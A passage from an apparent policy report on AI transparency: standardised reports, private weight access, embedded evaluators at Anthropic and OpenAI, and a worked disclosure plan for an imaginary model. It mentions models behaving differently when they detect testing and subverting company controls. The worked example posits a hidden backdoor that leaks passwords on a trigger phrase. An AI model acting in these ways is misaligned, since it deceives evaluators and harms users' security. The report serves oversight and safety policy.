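As more governments pass such laws, developers will have to answer similar questions in slightly different forms. According to Crowell & Moring, New York's attorney general created a unit in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI safety law. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues proposed that developers regularly publish one standard report, which could reduce the cost of complying with several sets of rules.

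The idea comes from the transparency reports used in social media. In 2010 Google began publishing how many requests it received from governments to remove content or hand over information. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports. The best of these reports collected the information in one place, organised it around specific questions and gave enough context for outsiders to understand it. Their main weakness was that companies chose what to report and how to count it.

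Bommasani and colleagues therefore want outsiders to decide what the report must contain, and they want developers to use a common format that allows comparison and to explain how they calculated each figure. They list 100 items for the report and found that 57 were not in any of the six government policies they checked, which included the EU AI Act.

Outsiders should choose the questions a company answers, as an example from EU law for online platforms shows. The law required X to report how many content moderators it had for each language. X had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish. A company free to choose its own statistics would have had little reason to publish that comparison.

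A standard question doesn't guarantee a useful answer. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's AI model research centre, CRFM, includes a question about how OpenAI acquired its training data, with options such as crawling the web and buying licences. The answer is based on a sentence in OpenAI's system card that mentions public information, material from partners, and text from users and trainers. The report notes that the exact methods remain unclear. Readers can at least see that OpenAI did not fully answer the question, which they might have missed in a long document that OpenAI designed itself.

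Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that social media companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to check their figures. A standard report makes claims easier to find and compare, but someone still has to check whether they are true.

### Private access to weights

A developer can give a few evaluators access to a model's weights without publishing them. Unlike people who can only query a hosted model, these evaluators can fine-tune the model, examine its internal workings and compare versions from different points in training.

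Evaluators have wanted this kind of access for years. In an assessment of GPT-4 quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC, the research group from which METR later separated, said it would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

Evaluators have another reason to ask for deep access to more recent models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, showed that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers may wrongly conclude that it behaves well in general. Someone who can also examine its reasoning and internal workings has a better chance of noticing that it has detected the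 test.

Unlike publication, private access lets outsiders run worst-case tests while the developer can still decide not to release the weights, and it keeps copies away from people with bad intentions. But far fewer people can study the model, and a researcher the developer has never heard of can't try an unusual idea on it. Private access can replace publication as a way to check a model's safety, but it can't give customers privacy or independence.

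The security risk depends mainly on where the weights are kept. If the developer sends copies to five organisations, a thief can choose the one with the weakest protection. It is much safer to keep the weights on the developer's machines and let evaluators fine-tune and examine them there. The evaluators may still learn trade secrets. Reuters reported that AI companies had discussed having their staff watch visiting evaluators and preventing evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Watching the evaluators might protect secrets, but it would also show the company which problems they were investigating.

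Independence is harder to protect. The developer chooses the evaluators, owns the equipment and can end the arrangement, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Payment can make this worse. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

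Some evaluators do not accept payment. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, takes no money from OpenAI for its assessment at the company, although OpenAI provides computing, equipment and office space. This removes one conflict of interest, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's permission to continue.

### The pledges of September 2026

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, and evaluators can't learn that from the weights.

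In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" at his company. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord, promising to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

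Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

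#### Anthropic and METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators could instead examine that information and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. The company can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. METR may criticise the redactions in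 public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third, which combines similar publishing rights with employee-like access. SecureBio, which helped test gpt-oss, started in the first tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Expanding access as trust grows makes sense, but readers should give less weight to first-tier reports because the company must approve their publication.

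METR's first high-access report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

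The outcome is better than it may appear because METR was able to disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence and to list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust. That is still a lot, particularly since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could help by checking whether it reached the same conclusions.

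#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations have different tasks:

- METR looks for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that OpenAI did not intend, in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses reward signals.
- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls.
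- Transluce spends six weeks, from early December, examining whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, monitors training runs and helps to correct unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

These are worthwhile investigations by credible organisations, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

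Access to staff is also limited. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find things the evaluators have missed. An employee is less likely to raise a concern if the company will hear about the conversation before it happens.

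According to thezvi, three OpenAI safety employees had recently lost their jobs, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to speak to assessors.

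OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, so the terms may change, though OpenAI decides whether that happens.

The limits on publication may matter most. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased at the time. If Transluce found warning signs in a similar model, it could tell the committee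 but not Hugging Face or the public.

Evaluators also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. The investigators acknowledged this problem in their own report, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from Mother Jones, which is not neutral because its parent company is suing OpenAI.

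Better access will not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the specific settings of a test. An embedded evaluator can see and try more settings, but may still miss one where the results do not hold.

A developer can make invited evaluators' reports more credible by letting someone else choose the evaluators and agreeing in advance how long they will stay. The easiest step is to let them publish what they asked for, what the developer refused and how each refusal or redaction affected their conclusions. Transluce has negotiated most of these rights at OpenAI. Every evaluator should have them, including those just starting to work with a company, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a clean result only reflects a narrow investigation.

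## A worked example: a disclosure plan for one model

Wrenfield is an imaginary company, and Wren is its first large model. The scores, dates and user numbers in this example are illustrative, except where a named source supplies them. Wrenfield plans to launch Wren on 1 March as a hosted assistant that can search the web, run code and edit files in a customer's project. The company expects 50,000 daily users. Several customers have asked for the weights so they can run Wren on their own machines.

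Wrenfield fine-tuned a worst-case version of Wren and tested it. This version scores 60 on hacking tasks, the same as the best open-weight model, while the best closed models score 80. In biology it scores 35, below the best open-weight model's 50. But Wren's weights fit on a single graphics processor, and the open model that matches it at hacking needs eight. Publishing Wren would therefore give many more people access to a level of hacking skill that open models already have.

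DeepSeek's rules, which treat each risk area separately, would put Wren at L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology. Tse and colleagues use zones instead. A developer can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Wren is probably yellow because of its hacking ability.

### The plan

| Artefact | Recipient | Date | Removals | Reason |
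|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Auditors, on Wrenfield's servers; perhaps the public later | Auditors from 4 January; no date for the public | None | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy |
| Architecture file | The public | With the weights | None | People need it to load the weights and have little use for it before then |
| System prompt | The public | 1 March, then with every change | Credentials, which must also come out of the live prompt | Users can see which instructions steer the answers |
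| Tool descriptions | The public | 1 March, then with every change | Internal addresses and customer names | Users can see what Wren is able to do to their files |
| Filter rules | Categories to the public; full rules to auditors | 1 March; auditors from 4 January | Thresholds and blocklists, from the public copy | Users can challenge a mistaken block, and attackers get little help |
| Model spec | The public | 1 February | None | People can object to a rule before launch |
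| Evaluation results | Summary to the public; full results to auditors | 1 March; auditors from 4 January | Test questions and fine-tuning recipes, from the summary | Customers can compare models, and the questions stay usable |
| Training-data summary | The public | 1 March | Personal data and the prices of licences | Customers can't work out the sources from the weights |
| Safety classifier | Auditors, on Wrenfield's servers | From 4 January | None | Attackers could practise against a copy |
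| Incident log | Public list; full records to regulators | Monthly from 1 April; serious incidents at once | Users' identities, and details of flaws that Wrenfield hasn't fixed | Outsiders can see whether a fault is part of a pattern |

Wrenfield has not set a date for publishing the weights. Before it publishes them, software maintainers must have fixed 90% of the serious flaws that Wren found in their code, and a new worst-case test must show that Wren is still no better at hacking than the best open-weight model.

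According to Axios, Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for a fixed two weeks while it strengthened its controls, and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime. Two weeks may be enough to finish a set of tests, but it gives other people very little time to repair software. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. Z.ai also let maintainers of open-source software have a GLM model scan their code. Wrenfield should copy this part of the approach, so that volunteers can benefit from Wren's hacking skill before anyone can download the model.

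Wrenfield can't rely on trained refusals to make earlier publication safe. Some models can withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack that long may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The public summary of the evaluation results should compare Wren with both open and closed models. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2, which it judged to be probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed US models. If Wrenfield published only the comparison with closed models, Wren would look harmless.

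A small company may have no written procedures for any of this. METR (2025) offers a template that draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and is free for anyone to use. METR doesn't consider the template state of the art, so Wrenfield would have to add its own tests and limits.

### A faulty prompt and faulty weights

Suppose a new line in the system prompt makes Wren delete files that it wrongly takes for duplicates. Wrenfield finds the fault after three days and replaces the line on the fourth. One measure of exposure is the user-day, meaning one person using the faulty version for one day. If the fourth day counts in full, the exposure is:

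$$50{,}000 \times 4 = 200{,}000 \text{ user-days}$$

Now suppose the same fault is in weights that Wrenfield has published and people have downloaded 10,000 times. If every download becomes one working copy with five daily users, the fault again affects 50,000 people. Wrenfield publishes corrected weights on the fourth day. Holders of 70% of the copies install them by that evening, an optimistic assumption, and the rest never do.

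Let $U$ be the number of daily users, $d$ the days until the correction, $r$ the share of users whose copies never get it, and $T$ the total number of days counted:

$$E_{\text{prompt}} = Ud \qquad\qquad E_{\text{weights}} = Ud + rU(T-d)$$

After a year, the exposure from the weights is:

$$200{,}000 + 0.3 \times 50{,}000 \times 361 = 5{,}615{,}000 \text{ user-days}$$

This is 28 times the exposure from the prompt, and it grows by 15,000 user-days every day. Even if 99% of holders installed the correction, the year's exposure would be nearly double the prompt's.

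The real figure could be lower, because some downloads are duplicates and some holders will move to newer models, or higher, because others will pass copies on. User-days also measure only the opportunity for harm, not the harm itself. Some harm, such as the loss of a deleted file, remains after the prompt is replaced.

Three days is also a fairly quick discovery. Anthropic took four days to remove the line that capped the length of Claude Code's messages, and another fault lasted 15 days. On 26 March 2026, it changed the software to clear Claude's old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity, but a bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn of the session, which made Claude forgetful. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. A 15-day fault at Wrenfield would cause 750,000 user-days of exposure, still far less than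 the faulty weights would cause in a year.

Wrenfield can reduce the exposure by giving each new prompt to a tenth of its users first. If it caught the fault in the same four days, the exposure would be 20,000 user-days. It might take longer to notice the fault with fewer users, but the exposure would take 40 days to match four days of a full launch. Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude less intelligent, and a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

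### If a similar model is four months away

Wrenfield's sales team argues that another company will soon publish a model as small and as good at hacking as Wren, so withholding Wren's weights achieves nothing. Suppose the team is right and the rival model will appear in four months.

Suppose also that such a model, once in circulation, causes 3 units of harm from misuse and 5 units of benefit each month, and that people will use it for 36 months from today. If Wrenfield publishes now, the misuse and benefit begin four months earlier than they otherwise would, because people would get a similar model in four months anyway. If no rival ever appears, all 36 months of misuse and benefit result from Wrenfield's decision.

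| | Added misuse | Added benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival appears in four months | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 5 = 20 | +8 |
| No rival ever appears | 36 × 3 = 108 | 36 × 5 = 180 | +72 |

With constant monthly rates, the rival reduces the benefits and harms of Wrenfield's release by the same factor, so it can't make a harmful release beneficial. If misuse were 6 units a month, the net result would be −4 with a rival and −36 without one. The sales team's argument therefore shows that Wrenfield's decision matters less, but not that Wrenfield should publish.

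The monthly rates probably won't be constant, however. Misuse is likely to do the most damage before maintainers have repaired the flaws that Wren can find. Suppose misuse would cause 8 units of harm a month for the first four months, while maintainers use their access to Wren's scans to make repairs, and 3 units a month afterwards.

| | Publish now | Publish after four months |
|---|---|---|
| Rival appears in four months | 20 − 32 = −12 | 0 |
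| No rival ever appears | 180 − 128 = +52 | 160 − 96 = +64 |

Waiting is now better in both cases, which is why Wrenfield's plan depends on repairs. If maintainers made no repairs during the four months, the delay would only postpone the most dangerous period.

People disagree about which rates are realistic. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can, which is a good reason to expect more harm in the early months. Delangue's argument is a good reason to expect large benefits, but Wrenfield can provide some of them before publication by scanning maintainers' code.

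The four-month figure is also uncertain. It matches Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag between open and closed models, but in October Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Both figures measure how long open models take to match closed ones, whereas Wrenfield needs to know how soon a small open model will match a large one. Wrenfield should repeat the calculation with lags of two and twelve months.

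The calculation also assumes that a rival model would add no further misuse once Wren was available. If each new model brings in some new attackers, Wrenfield has to consider the total harm from successive releases as well.

### If Wren reaches the frontier in hacking

Suppose the worst-case version of Wren scores 80 on the hacking tests instead of 60. Wren is now L3 for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's rules, though still L1 for biology. Three rows of the plan change:

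- **Weights.** Wrenfield drops its plan to publish after the repairs. It would need new evidence of a clear safety margin, and if Wren crossed a red line, Tse and colleagues would have it suspend the release.
- **Architecture file.** Wrenfield keeps this back with the weights.
- **Training-data summary.** Wrenfield leaves out how it taught Wren to hack. Axios reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and a detailed description of such environments could help others do the same.

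The other rows, including the one for the system prompt, stay the same, but Wrenfield should let only vetted defenders use Wren's strongest hacking functions on the hosted service.

The four-month calculation also becomes less favourable to publishing. By publishing at the frontier, Wrenfield would remove the lag between closed and open models, which the UK AI Security Institute calls defenders' preparation time. If a rival were six months away and early misuse stayed at 8 units a month, the release would add 48 units of misuse and 30 of benefit.

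### If the prompt contains dangerous techniques

Suppose Wren scores 60 again, but an engineer has put a list of laboratory techniques in the system prompt so that Wren will refuse to explain them. The list describes each technique in enough detail for somebody to follow.

The system prompt and filter rules rows change. Wrenfield moves the list from the live prompt, where users might extract it, to a private file that only the filter uses. It can still publish the prompt on 1 March, with a note that it has removed a list of dangerous techniques. Alongside the note, it publishes an outside specialist's confirmation that the list contained nothing else. In the filter rules row, Wrenfield adds the list to the thresholds and blocklists that the public doesn't see. Auditors who are qualified to handle the list can read it on Wrenfield's servers. The weights row doesn't change, because moving the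 list doesn't affect what Wren learned in training.

If Wrenfield noticed the list only after publishing it, the earlier calculation for a faulty prompt would no longer apply, because readers would still have the techniques after the fourth day.

### If an auditor finds hidden behaviour

Suppose instead that in February an auditor discovers that Wren copies a project's passwords into a web search whenever a file contains a certain phrase. The auditor may have found this only because Wrenfield had provided access to the weights.

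Wrenfield has to postpone the launch, and several rows change:

- **Weights.** Auditors keep their access so that they can investigate. Wrenfield stops considering publication until it has removed the behaviour and they have tested the new version.
- **Evaluation results.** The old scores no longer describe the model that Wrenfield will launch, so it repeats the tests and publishes the auditor's finding with the new results.
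- **Training-data summary.** If the behaviour came from a poisoned dataset, Wrenfield names the dataset so that other developers can check whether they used it.
- **Incident log.** This becomes the first entry. Wrenfield leaves out the trigger phrase until it has a repaired model.

Changing the system prompt row to include an instruction not to reveal passwords would not make it safe to launch on time. The hidden behaviour might override the instruction, and anyone who later ran the weights could leave it out.

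The response would be harder if Wrenfield had already published the weights. Wrenfield should then immediately warn everyone to cut Wren's access to the web and to replace any passwords the model could have read. It should also ask hosting sites to remove the files, although determined people would still find copies.

Removing the original files would not remove modified versions that others had uploaded under different names. Casper and colleagues describe ways to trace a model's descendants, but charting all the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Identifying marks in the weights can also become undetectable after fine-tuning, compression or merging. A company using a renamed descendant of Wren might read Wrenfield's warning and not realise it applied to their model.
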